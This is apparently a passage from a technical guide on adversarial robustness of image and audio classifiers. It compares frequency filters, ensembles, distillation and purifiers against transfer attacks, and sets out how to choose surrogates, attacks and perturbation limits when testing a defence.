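**A transfer attacker can use BPDA or EOT on a surrogate that has a similar filter in front of it.** An attacker who can query the target doesn't need to know what the filter is, because a surrogate trained on the target's labels also learns any effect the filter has on them. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained surrogates this way in *Beware the Black-Box*, as Papernot and colleagues had done, and crafted examples with six standard attacks. They tested nine defences, including feature distillation and the distribution classifier, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small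 pictures of clothing). Seven improved accuracy by less than 25 points over an undefended network.

### Spectral decomposition against patches

Some attackers print a conspicuous pattern on cardboard or clothing to hide a person from a camera. The pattern can change pixels by any amount but covers only part of the picture, so a filter for faint noise does little against it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence meant to find the pattern and blur it.

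Adversarial spectrum defence (ASD) converts the picture to greyscale and splits it into three levels of Haar detail, from fine to coarse. It marks every area where the detail is unusually strong and blurs those areas in the original picture. Blurring can also remove a small or distant person, so ASD runs the detector four times, with zero to three levels of detail, and merges the results. The detector has also had adversarial training to handle patterns too faint for ASD to mark.

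The researchers designed three attacks against ASD. One followed the gradient of the whole system, another also penalised strong detail in the pattern, and the third kept the pattern's pixel values within a narrow range. They scored the detector by average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many false alarms it raises. ASD scored 96.1% on clean pictures. Under the most effective of the three attacks, it scored 88.0% for a printed patch, while the adversarially trained detector alone scored 55.5%. Across two patch attacks and two clothing attacks, ASD averaged 68.7%, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier defence.

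In their theoretical argument for ASD, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change in pixel values produces little wavelet detail, but this does not support their conclusion that an attacker who avoids strong detail can make only small changes. A large patch of uniform colour has no detail inside it, however much it differs from the original picture. Converting to greyscale also hides patterns whose colours are equally bright. The attack that penalised strong detail could in principle have found such patterns, but it lowered the score by only two points more than the plain gradient attack did, so the experiments support ASD better than the theory does.

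The same tests included feature distillation, which Liu and colleagues had designed for faint perturbations. Adding it to the adversarially trained detector lowered the average score under the four attacks from 33.4% to 31.4%, and the clean score from 96.0% to 89.9%. A filter can make a robust model worse if it removes details the model needs without removing the adversarial perturbation.

### Retraining the classifier behind the filter

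Nearly all the results so far come from filters applied only at test time, with a classifier trained on unfiltered pictures. Clean accuracy falls partly because the filtered pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. Training the classifier on filtered pictures reduces this mismatch and so allows a harsher filter. For example, the Barrage of Random Transforms applies a random selection of operations such as JPEG compression, swirling, added noise and colour changes. According to Mahmood and colleagues, it needs a retrained classifier to reach acceptable clean accuracy.

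Retraining can also reduce transfer, as Bernhard and colleagues found with low-pass filters. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures processed by feature distillation and attacked it with examples from a surrogate trained on the originals. Average accuracy rose from 56% in the earlier test to 81% with the one-pass version, and from 91% to 99% with the two-pass version. These gains do not show how much retraining helped, because the attacker had also lost access to the classifier's gradients.

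To separate the effect of filtering from that of retraining, a builder needs to test the same transferred examples on the original classifier with and without the filter, and on the retrained classifier with the filter. At least one surrogate should also be trained on filtered pictures.

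## Combining defences across the pixel and frequency domains

A second defence is worth adding only if it stops attacks that get past the first. Published gains against transfer attacks range from zero to nearly 40 points, and some of the highest scores come from tests in which the attacker knew nothing about one of the combined defences.

### Three designs and their assumptions

In a series design, the image passes through several steps, such as a wavelet filter, a network that restores detail, and the classifier. This should reduce transfer if the attacker's surrogate has no such filter and the classifier can withstand any perturbation that remains after filtering. The steps don't fail independently, because each one receives the previous one's output, including any damage to the image.

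A shared network takes in both pixel values and frequency coefficients and learns to combine them. This should reduce attack transfer if the network learns to rely on patterns that surrogate models don't use, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The network may make little use of one representation, and an attacker can compute a single gradient through both.

An ensemble has separate models for the two representations and takes a vote, or raises an alarm when they disagree. This design depends most on independent errors. Suppose 30% of transferred examples fool each of three members. If the errors are independent, the share that fools a majority is

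$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.216 \quad \text{for } p = 0.3$$

If the same 30% of examples fool all three members, they also fool the majority, so voting gives no benefit. When the members are weak, voting can even be worse than using a single member. If 60% of examples fool each member and the errors are independent, 64.8% fool the majority.

Training one model on pixels and another on DCT coefficients does not by itself make their errors independent. The DCT keeps all the information in an image and preserves the length of a perturbation, so both models can learn the same decision boundary. Any difference between them has to come from the architecture, the training, or discarding some of the frequency information.

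### The test case from audio

Audio is the clearest test because time-domain and frequency-domain models are both in common use. Time-domain models take the waveform as input, while frequency-domain models usually take a Mel-spectrogram, which records a sound's energy in each frequency band over time and discards the phase.

Tian, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, attacked both kinds with the momentum iterative method. They used 1,000 one-second clips from UrbanSound8k, a set of city noises, all of which the models had classified correctly. These are the attack success rates:

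| Surrogates | Time-domain model | Frequency-domain model |
|---|---|---|
| Time domain only | 96.0% | 19.0% |
| Frequency domain only | 23.7% | 88.6% |
| Both, equal weights | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| Both, adaptive weights | 96.6% | 89.8% |

Examples made for one domain rarely worked in the other, as a defender would hope. At most 19.0% of the examples made for the time domain fooled both models. But with adaptive weights, at least 86.4% of examples fooled both, since 3.4% failed on one model and 10.2% on the other.

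The joint attack works because converting a waveform into a spectrogram is differentiable, so the frequency model's gradient can reach the waveform. The attack maximises the loss of a weighted sum of the two models' logits:

$$\eta\, f_{\text{time}} + (1-\eta)\, f_{\text{freq}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\rho-1)}}$$

With equal weights, the time-domain model dominated the updates. Tian and colleagues therefore measure how similar the output of a joint step is to the output of a step against each model alone. The ratio $\rho$ is the similarity for the frequency model divided by the similarity for the time model. If $\rho$ falls to 0.9, the joint step is closer to the time model's step, so with their setting of $k = 3$ the time model's weight $\eta$ drops to 0.43 and the frequency model's weight is 0.57.

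The joint attack looks less powerful on unfamiliar models. The success rates in the last two rows match those the paper lists for the two surrogates, so they apply to an attacker who already has the defender's models. On five other models in each domain, the adaptive attack succeeded 36.5% of the time in the time domain and 39.3% in the frequency domain, compared with 36.0% and 35.4% for equal weights. The adversarially trained model in each group was fooled only 6.8% and 6.1% of the time, though neither surrogate was adversarially trained. Using two domains mainly stops attackers who overlook one of them, and adversarial training seems to protect better against attackers who target both.

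### A wavelet filter with a regenerator

Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed a series defence for someone who can query a classifier but has neither its parameters nor its training data. It has four steps:

1. Generate synthetic images and train a surrogate on the classifier's answers to them, just as an attacker would.
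2. Split each image with a two-level wavelet transform. Keep the coarse version and the largest $k$% of the detail coefficients, and set the rest to zero.
3. Train a second network, the regenerator, to restore the lost detail. Its loss compares the restored image with the original, both in pixels and in the surrogate's outputs.
4. Put the filter and the regenerator in front of the original classifier.

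To choose $k$, the defender counts how many clean and attacked synthetic images keep their original label after filtering, and raises $k$ until the count levels off. On CIFAR-10 it levelled off at $k = 16\%$. Keeping 50% of the detail preserved all of the clean accuracy but removed much less of the perturbation than keeping 16%.

The test is a real transfer attack. The attacker queries the complete defended system, trains a surrogate on its answers, and sends it examples crafted on that surrogate with a limit of 8/255. The target was AlexNet, a small convolutional network, and the attacker used either the same architecture or a reduced version of it. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD:

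| Defence | Clean | Reduced AlexNet surrogate | AlexNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58% | 4.53% | 2.19% |
| Filter only | 77.92% | 24.55% | 14.04% |
| Regenerator only | 77.03% | 28.32% | 15.09% |
| Both | 73.77% | 42.71% | 31.72% |

Both parts contribute, but how well they combine depends on the surrogate. With the reduced AlexNet, their separate gains add up to 43.8 points, but the combined gain is 38.2. With the full AlexNet, the separate gains add up to 24.8 points, and the combined gain is 29.5. The choice of surrogate could therefore determine whether the parts appear to overlap or reinforce each other in an ablation.

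A poorly chosen filter can also fail to improve the defence. When Nayak and colleagues replaced the wavelet filter with a Fourier low-pass filter, the filter and regenerator together reached 27.05% against the reduced AlexNet surrogate, slightly below the regenerator alone.

Stronger surrogates lower accuracy more, and with a ResNet-18 surrogate, accuracy under PGD fell to 21.93%. The surrogates also had no filter. Adding one and attacking through it with BPDA would probably lower accuracy further. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in all these tests (for example, 50.63% compared with 42.71%), so AutoAttack is not the worst case for transferred examples.

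### Trans-defense

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, combine a shared network with a series design. Their denoiser reads the picture as both pixels and wavelet coefficients, and a retrained classifier labels the result:

1. A wavelet transform splits the picture into a half-size coarse version and three sets of detail coefficients.
2. One transformer block extracts features from the pixels, and another extracts them from the sum of the three detail sets.
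3. A cross-attention layer merges the two, using the pixel features to decide which detail features matter.
4. The denoiser repeats these steps on the coarse version at half and quarter size, then merges all three scales into a cleaned picture.
5. After training the denoiser to reproduce clean pictures, the defender freezes it and retrains the classifier on denoised versions of attacked pictures.

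On CIFAR-10, the momentum iterative method reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-34 from 92.11% to 1.31%. With the denoiser alone, accuracy was 68.75%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 83.95%. Across four attacks, retraining added 8 to 15 percentage points.

These scores are hard to interpret because Pramanick and colleagues do not state whether the attacks took the denoiser into account. Their result for adversarial training suggests that the attacks were weak. It was 64.81% under PGD with a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), whereas Fu and colleagues measured 51.24% under PGD at only 8/255. Pramanick and colleagues also report no clean accuracy for the defended system and no result for a transfer attack from a separately trained surrogate.

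There is no evidence that the wavelet branch helps. The ablations remove the retraining and reduce the number of attention heads from four to one, which lowers accuracy under PGD from 83.29% to 62.61%, but none removes the wavelet features. A denoiser of the same size that takes only pixels as input might do just as well.

### An autoencoder in front of a distilled student

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining an input filter with adversarial distillation. The filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Because it is trained only on clean images, it should move an attacked image closer to the clean ones. It has only three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and it works on pixels rather than frequencies.

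The method first trains the autoencoder, then adversarially trains a teacher that receives images only through it. The student learns from this teacher by AdaAD. The autoencoder sits in front of both networks, so the attacks during training also pass through it.

The results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 depend almost entirely on what the attacker knows. The transfer attacks come from two adversarially trained surrogates:

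| Attack | AdaAD | AdaAD with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, autoencoder kept secret | 51.15% | 85.15% |
| AutoAttack from ResNet-34 | 66.94% | 68.23% |
| AutoAttack from VGG-16 | 72.82% | 72.81% |
| PGD from ResNet-34 | 64.27% | 64.24% |
| PGD from VGG-16 | 67.20% | 66.42% |

The 34-point gain requires the autoencoder to remain secret, as Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who has the student's gradients but doesn't know about the autoencoder lowers accuracy by only 0.12 points from its clean value of 85.27%, while an attacker with only a surrogate lowers it by up to 21 points. Gradient masking produces the same warning sign, in which access to the model's gradients makes an attack weaker. A likely reason is that the student was trained only on the autoencoder's outputs, so its gradients on raw images are a poor guide to the whole system.

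Another of their results supports this. A student distilled without any adversarial examples had 1.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, which rose to 77.74% when the secret autoencoder was added. The autoencoder is a three-layer filter and is unlikely to have made that student robust. Li, Yin and colleagues also argue that the high scores show robustness to query attacks, since AutoAttack includes one. But a real query attacker sends images to the complete system and receives outputs that already reflect the autoencoder, so keeping it secret gives much less protection against query attacks.

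The autoencoder did help adversarial training without a teacher. After 200 epochs, it raised accuracy on transferred AutoAttack examples from 62.79% to 68.02% with the ResNet-34 surrogate and from 67.71% to 71.09% with VGG-16. Distillation alone reached 66.94% and 72.82%, so the two improvements seem to overlap. None of these systems was tested against transfer attacks with a frequency filter in front of a distilled student, and the autoencoder results give little reason to expect that the gains from each would be additive.

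### Frequency experts inside one network

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) point out in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* that low-pass filtering the input permanently discards useful information. A network can avoid this by adjusting frequencies internally. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) uses this approach during adversarial training and reports better results against both white-box and transfer attacks.

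In *TaFD* (Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling), Xie, He and Fang (2026) use frequencies for a different purpose, to make one network withstand several kinds of attack. Training against small pixel changes and colour shifts together often works badly, and they explain the conflict using the gradient of the loss. To classify well, the gradient $g$ must have a component of at least $C$ along some useful direction $u$. The shortest such gradient under the L2 norm has length $C/\|u\|$. For the network to ignore colour shifts, $g$ must also be perpendicular to every colour direction, which raises the minimum length to $C/d$, where $d$ is the distance from $u$ to the space of colour directions. If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and colour shifts act along the first axis, the minimum rises from $C$ to $1.25C$. With a longer gradient, a small pixel change can raise the loss faster.

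TaFD therefore gives different attacks their own parameters:

1. During training, it measures how each type of attacked image spreads its energy over low, middle and high frequencies, in brightness and in colour.
2. It groups the attack types into six clusters with similar spectra.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the cluster from the image.
4. At the start of each stage of the main network, a mask for the predicted cluster reweights the frequencies of the internal features, and a convolution reserved for that cluster processes the result.

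The tests are white-box, with BPDA to get gradients through the switch between clusters. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 averaged 31.9% over seven attacks, compared with 25.6% for the best earlier methods. The ablation separates the effect of the frequency masks from that of the reserved convolutions:

| Version | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Five colour attacks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
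| Full system | 13.6% | 33.8% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| No frequency masks | 15.1% | 23.6% | 33.4% | 29.4% |
| No clusters | 10.0% | 25.8% | 29.3% | 26.0% |

The reserved convolutions account for 3.4 points of the average and the frequency masks for 2.5. More than half of the masks' contribution comes from the L2 attack, and they made the network slightly worse under the L-infinity attack. Training against the L-infinity attack alone gives 25.5%, so TaFD is a poor choice if small pixel changes are the only concern. It makes more sense for a system that must also handle colour shifts.

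Xie, He and Fang also attacked the small classifier that picks the cluster. Their L-infinity attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, but the main network's robust accuracy did not fall. They suggest that a perturbation loses strength when it is reshaped to look like another cluster. Pursuing two goals at once may also have made the attack worse at both. Good adaptive attacks are difficult to design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that had already been tested against attempted adaptive attacks.

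### Whether weak defences add up

The main objection to all these combinations is that an attacker can target every part at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this objection in *Adversarial Example Defenses* on three combined defences, using a white-box attacker who knew each defence in full.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. If the outputs differ too much, it flags the picture as adversarial. The two copies were meant to complement each other, since reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures attacked without knowledge of the defence.

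He et al. first beat each part separately, succeeding on every image at the recommended settings. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colour levels raised the average L2 length of the perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still too small to notice. Smoothing did not raise it. They then found perturbations that gave similar outputs on all the copies, so the detector measured no disagreement. An ensemble of specialist classifiers also failed, as did a set of three unrelated detectors, which took hardly more distortion to evade than the strongest of them alone. Examples made for one defence often worked on others, so the parts had much the same weaknesses.

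Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, argue that many weak input transformations can form an effective ensemble if they are diverse enough. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, increase diversity through training, by reducing the overlap between the sets of perturbations that fool each member.

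*DVERGE* (2020) builds on the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. For each pair of members, it makes a picture that looks like one training image, $x_s$, but that member $j$ represents internally like a different image, $x$. Member $i$ then learns to label it by what it looks like. In the form given by *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), member $i$ minimises the average of

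$$\sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{CE}\big(y_s,\, h^i(\tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

where $h^i$ is the member's output, $\tilde{x}_j$ is the picture made to mislead member $j$, and $y_s$ is the label of $x_s$. Each member thus learns to resist the patterns that fool the others. *TRS* (2021) encourages the members to have different gradients and smoother outputs.

Choosing dissimilar models for an ensemble can also help. *TREND* (2020) reports that ensembles are more robust when adversarial examples transfer poorly between their members. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) found that transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks is generally low, and proposed combining them. Neither approach requires a frequency-domain model.

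The objection and the reply mostly concern different attackers. A diverse ensemble can stop examples crafted on a single surrogate and still fail against someone who attacks all its members together, as in the audio experiment. Transfer attackers can also use several surrogates, and according to *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), examples transfer better when those surrogates are more numerous and more varied. A defender should therefore rely on diversity only to the extent that it protects against examples crafted on surrogates as varied as the ensemble.

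### An ablation plan

For a frequency filter combined with a distilled student, five versions are enough to separate the contributions:

| Version | Filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Adversarially trained without a teacher |
| B | Yes | Same as A |
| C | No | Distilled student |
| D | Yes | Same as C |
| E | Yes | Student distilled on filtered images |

All the classifiers should have the same architecture and training time. C minus A gives the effect of distillation, D minus C the effect of the filter on the student, and E minus D the effect of training the student behind the filter. To see whether the filter and distillation overlap, the builder compares the filter's effect on the two classifiers:

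$$(D - C) - (B - A)$$

A negative result means the filter helps the distilled student less than it helps the other classifier. Clean accuracy needs the same comparisons, since each part of the defence may lower it by a few percentage points.

The builder should run all five versions on one fixed set of transferred examples, then on examples from surrogates that include the filter. If the filter's gain disappears on the second set, it depended on the attacker not knowing about the filter. Net accuracy can also hide how many classifications the filter changes. Suppose version C misclassifies 300 of 1,000 transferred examples, and the filter corrects 60 of them but causes 50 new errors. Accuracy rises by only one percentage point, although 110 outcomes changed. A milder filter might offset fewer of the corrections with new errors.

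Any gain from adding a frequency component may come from the extra parameters, so the defence needs a control of equal size. In a shared network, the control replaces the frequency branch with a second pixel branch. In an ensemble, it replaces the frequency-domain member with another pixel-domain member trained from a different random seed. For a low-pass filter, a useful control is random noise that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount. Scores vary between random seeds, so confirming a gain of less than a point takes several training runs.

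## How to test a defence against transfer attacks

A transfer test measures a defence only against the surrogates and attacks the tester chose. Testing every surrogate is infeasible. Cox and Bunzel argue that the space of possible perturbations is too large to search, and that nobody can map where two models' errors overlap. The tester therefore has to pick a few attackers to represent the rest, and a defence can look strong simply because those attackers were weak. It helps to write down the choices, in the order given here, before seeing any scores.

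### State what the attacker knows

The statement should cover the training data, the target's architecture, the defence and access to the target's answers.

Mahmood and colleagues gave their attackers 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training set. A defence's gain over an undefended network did not always shrink, as expected, when the attacker had more data. On CIFAR-10, feature distillation gained 13.8 points when the attacker had all the data, and little or nothing when the attacker had less. This is probably because a surrogate trained on more data fools the undefended network more often, which leaves the defence more room to improve on it. Reporting accuracy alongside the gain avoids this confusion.

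The main test should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, estimated how much a defender gains by hiding whether the target has any defence. In their game, the defender sometimes deploys an undefended model so that the attacker cannot be sure a defence is present. Across nine attacks and two datasets, this secrecy improved accuracy by at most 1.04 points. Hiding the details of a filter can help far more, as the secret autoencoder showed, but only while those details stay secret. A score that depends on secrecy can appear beside the main one, labelled as such.

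The tester should state how many inputs the attacker may send to the target and whether the target returns probabilities or only a label. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs also gives the attacker less to train on, because rejected images come back without a label. Attacks that use the target's answers to refine a single image need a separate test. Mahmood and colleagues left these attacks out because a little randomness in the defence often stops them, so their results don't measure how well a defence resists such attacks.

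### Choose the surrogates

Each surrogate stands for an attacker with certain knowledge:

| Surrogate | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained on similar data | Knows nothing about the defence |
| Public model with the same kind of defence | Knows the type of defence |
| The teacher, or another student of the same teacher | Knows which teacher the defender used |
| Model behind the same filter, or a similar one | Knows about the filter |
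| Model trained on the target's answers | Can query the target |

Many published tests use only undefended surrogates, which makes defences look better than they are. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks from 18 surrogates against 163 other models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the average error rate by 4.61 points. The best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. Testers don't need to find the most robust surrogate, though. Across ten defended surrogates of varying robustness, Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between a surrogate's own robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred.

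Attacks transfer better from a surrogate model that shares the target's defence than from one that shares only its architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it on two of 500 images (0.4%), while examples from three adversarially trained models with quite different architectures fooled it about 7% of the time. A tester who used only the ordinary ResNet-50 would have found the target almost perfectly resistant.

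The same mistake is possible with purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps in front of a classifier and ran PGD through both, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. The resulting examples got past DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% when a simple blurring filter replaced the three-step purifier. The surrogate and the target shared the same classifier and differed only in the purifier, so an attacker without a copy of the classifier would do worse. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image, or about 38 hours for 1,000 images, which is practical for most testers.

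The teacher is an obvious surrogate for attacking a distilled model, because the two may share errors and many teachers are public RobustBench models. Lee and Chung did not test attacks transferred from the teacher, so anyone building such a defence should. A second student, distilled from the same teacher with a different random seed, can serve as a surrogate to simulate an attacker who has guessed both the teacher and the training method.

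A surrogate trained on the target's answers should learn from the complete defended system, including its filter. Mahmood and colleagues compared such surrogates with ones trained on the original labels and found that largely the same defences performed best against both. A test with the original labels is therefore a reasonable first pass, but if the real system answers queries, the defence also needs testing against a surrogate trained on the system's answers.

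An undefended baseline needs to be tested with both defended and undefended surrogates, because findings conflict on which transfer better to undefended models. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates did far better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, using a perturbation limit of 16/255, found that PGD examples from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled undefended models of other architectures 6.2% of the time, while examples from an adversarially trained transformer fooled undefended models 78.5% of the time. The larger limit or the choice of architecture may explain the difference.

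Besides these matched surrogates, the set should include a variety of others. Cox and Bunzel suggest choosing them by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. They recommend more than two surrogates, and preferably five or more, with at least one similar to the target (a CKA of about 0.55 or higher) and one dissimilar (about 0.35 or lower). Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so these thresholds are near the ends of the usual range. The proposal is sensible, but Cox and Bunzel offer no experiment showing that it catches more failures than choosing surrogates at random.

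How well attacks transfer also depends on the surrogate's training and depth. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that surrogates from an intermediate point in training can transfer better than fully trained ones. It also reports highly misleading robustness estimates from surrogates that copy the target's architecture and training procedure, which testers had assumed to be the worst case. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that a surrogate of moderate depth can beat both shallower and deeper ones. Testers can cover part of this variation by saving a few checkpoints from each surrogate's training run, which requires almost no extra resources.

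The effect of the surrogate's random seed is easy to test. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a test that generates 10,000 adversarial examples from each of two surrogates that differ only in their random weights. The lower the share of examples with the same outcome for both surrogates, the more a result from one surrogate depends on the seed.

### Choose the attacks

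Nearly all transfer attacks build on I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, which moves the image in small steps as PGD does:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big\}, \qquad \alpha = \epsilon / T$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result back inside the limit and $T$ is the number of steps. With a limit of 16/255 and ten steps, each step changes a pixel value by 1.6/255. I-FGSM fools the surrogate very well but transfers poorly, because it overfits to the surrogate's loss. Each of the four families below corrects this in a different way and challenges a different assumption behind a defence.

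**Gradient stabilisation** smooths the path of the attack. The momentum iterative method, or MI-FGSM, does this with a running sum of gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

Suppose the normalised gradient for two pixel values is (0.7, 0.3) at the first step and (0.8, −0.2) at the second. I-FGSM moves the second value up and then back down. MI-FGSM instead follows the sign of a running sum of gradients. With the usual decay factor, $\mu = 1$, the sum after two steps is (1.5, 0.1), so both values keep rising. Later versions also average the gradient over nearby points, or look for a flat region where the loss stays high. A defence that stops I-FGSM but not these attacks only appeared robust because I-FGSM optimises poorly.

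**Input transformation** computes the gradient on altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation works on all of them. The copies may be resized and padded, shifted, dimmed or mixed with other pictures. One of the newer methods is the Segmented Gaussian Pyramid by Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*. It blurs the image, then drops every other row, every other column, or both, and repeats this on the smallest copy. With $m$ levels, the attack averages the gradient over the original and $3(m-1)$ smaller copies:

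$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{3m-2}\sum_{k=1}^{3m-2} \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)$$

Three levels give seven images, so ten steps take 70 gradient computations, compared with ten for I-FGSM. These attacks test whether resizing, blurring or shifting an image destroys the perturbation. They are essential for testing any defence with an input filter, as are the gradient approximations used to attack through the filter itself.

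**Surrogate ensembles** let the tester attack several models at once, usually through a weighted sum of their logits, but sometimes by averaging their probabilities or losses. A diverse defence relies on the target making different errors from other models, and an ensemble attack tests whether it does. The ensemble should include both convolutional networks and transformers. With equal weights, one model can dominate the updates, as happened in the audio experiment, so the tester should check that the attack fools every member.

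Some attacks build an ensemble from one surrogate by training it further at a high learning rate and saving checkpoints along the way. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this extra training removes some of a defended surrogate's robustness. Such an attack may therefore no longer represent an attacker with a defended surrogate, even if the results table labels it that way.

**Frequency-based attacks** alter the spectrum of the image before computing the gradient. The spectrum simulation method adds random noise $\xi$ and rescales every frequency by a random factor:

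$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x + \xi) \odot M\big), \qquad M \sim U(1-\rho,\, 1+\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, random scaling leaves each frequency at between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original strength. Different models rely on different frequencies, so this scaling simulates a range of possible targets. A typical run averages over 20 randomly scaled copies at each step.

Mixed-frequency inputs replace the fine detail. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, suspected that attacks overfit because ordinary surrogates tie high frequencies too closely to the label. Their attack keeps the low frequencies of the image $x$ and, in its simpler form, takes the high ones from another image $x'$:

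$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r \odot \mathcal{F}(x) + (1 - M_r) \odot \mathcal{F}(x')\big)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $M_r$ is 1 for frequencies within a radius $r$ of the lowest frequency and 0 elsewhere. The attack repeats this with several other images, scales the results and averages the gradients.

The Frequency-Space Attack works on both representations. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*, first alter the image:

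$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((\mathcal{F}(x) + \mathcal{F}(\xi \odot W)) \odot M\big), \qquad W_{h,w} = \frac{h+w}{H+W-2}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the row and column, and $H$ and $W$ without subscripts are the image's height and width. The attack then blurs and shrinks the gradient to get five versions, from fine to coarse. It enlarges these versions and adds them up. With the published settings, the coarsest version counts about 2.4 times as much as the finest. The attack then uses this sum in the momentum formula.

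Zheng and colleagues say that the weights $W_{h,w}$ strengthen high frequencies. But as printed, the weights multiply the noise before the transform, which makes the noise stronger towards one corner of the picture and leaves its average spectrum flat. Anyone reimplementing the attack from the paper should check the spectrum of the noise. The second stage favours coarse patterns, which a low-pass filter would tend to keep.

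Frequency-based attacks test whether a defence resists transfer attacks because it uses different frequencies from the surrogate model. None of the three attacks confines the final perturbation to a chosen frequency band, so testing a low-pass filter also requires the masked low-frequency attack of Sharma and colleagues.

One strong attack from each family is a reasonable minimum. Newer attacks are not always stronger. In a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based methods, which their designers had compared with weak baselines, did worse than an older one. Attacks can also rank differently on defended models than on ordinary ones, so the tester should choose them by their results against defences.

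### Fix the perturbation limit

The main test should use the perturbation limit for which the defence was built. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, whereas transfer benchmarks often use 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that a perturbation of 16/255 may cause errors just by damaging the picture, without exploiting any weakness shared by the source and target models. They recommend 4/255 for the main test, with any wrong label counting as a success. As a second test they use 16/255 but require a particular wrong label, which general damage is unlikely to produce. Requiring a particular label at 4/255 is too strict to be useful, since nearly every attack scores close to zero.

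Their concern is reasonable, but their experiments don't separate errors caused by image damage from errors caused by weaknesses the models share. Adding random noise of the same size as a control would help separate them. Suppose the attack causes errors on 20% of the images that the target got right before, and randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 16 causes errors on 12%. Much of the attack's success could then come from distortion alone. This control takes one extra run and is worth including at every perturbation limit.

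Plotting accuracy at several limits on perturbation size is more informative than reporting it at one, particularly for a filter that removes small perturbations completely and large ones hardly at all.

### Run the attacks

Before the final run, the builder freezes everything in the defence, including filter strengths and rejection thresholds. The tester then creates the adversarial examples once and sends the same files to every version of the system. Comparing versions on different examples would mix the effect of the defence with random variation in the attack.

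The tester should save the examples as ordinary images, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because a real attacker usually sends a file with whole-number colour values. Saving rounds the values, so a change of 0.4 steps disappears. With a limit of 0.03, which is 7.65 steps, a perturbation at the limit rounds up to 8 and exceeds it, so the tester should round towards the original value. PNG is better than JPEG for the main test because JPEG compression is itself a filter and would give every system an extra defence.

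The tester also needs to measure how often each attack fools its own surrogate. If an attack fails on its surrogate, a low success rate on the target shows only that the attack was weak. If the defence is randomised, the tester needs to run each image several times.

When a defence is tested on 1,000 images and its accuracy is near 60%, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. A difference of one or two points between separately tested defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Testing both on the same images makes smaller differences detectable.

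### Report the result

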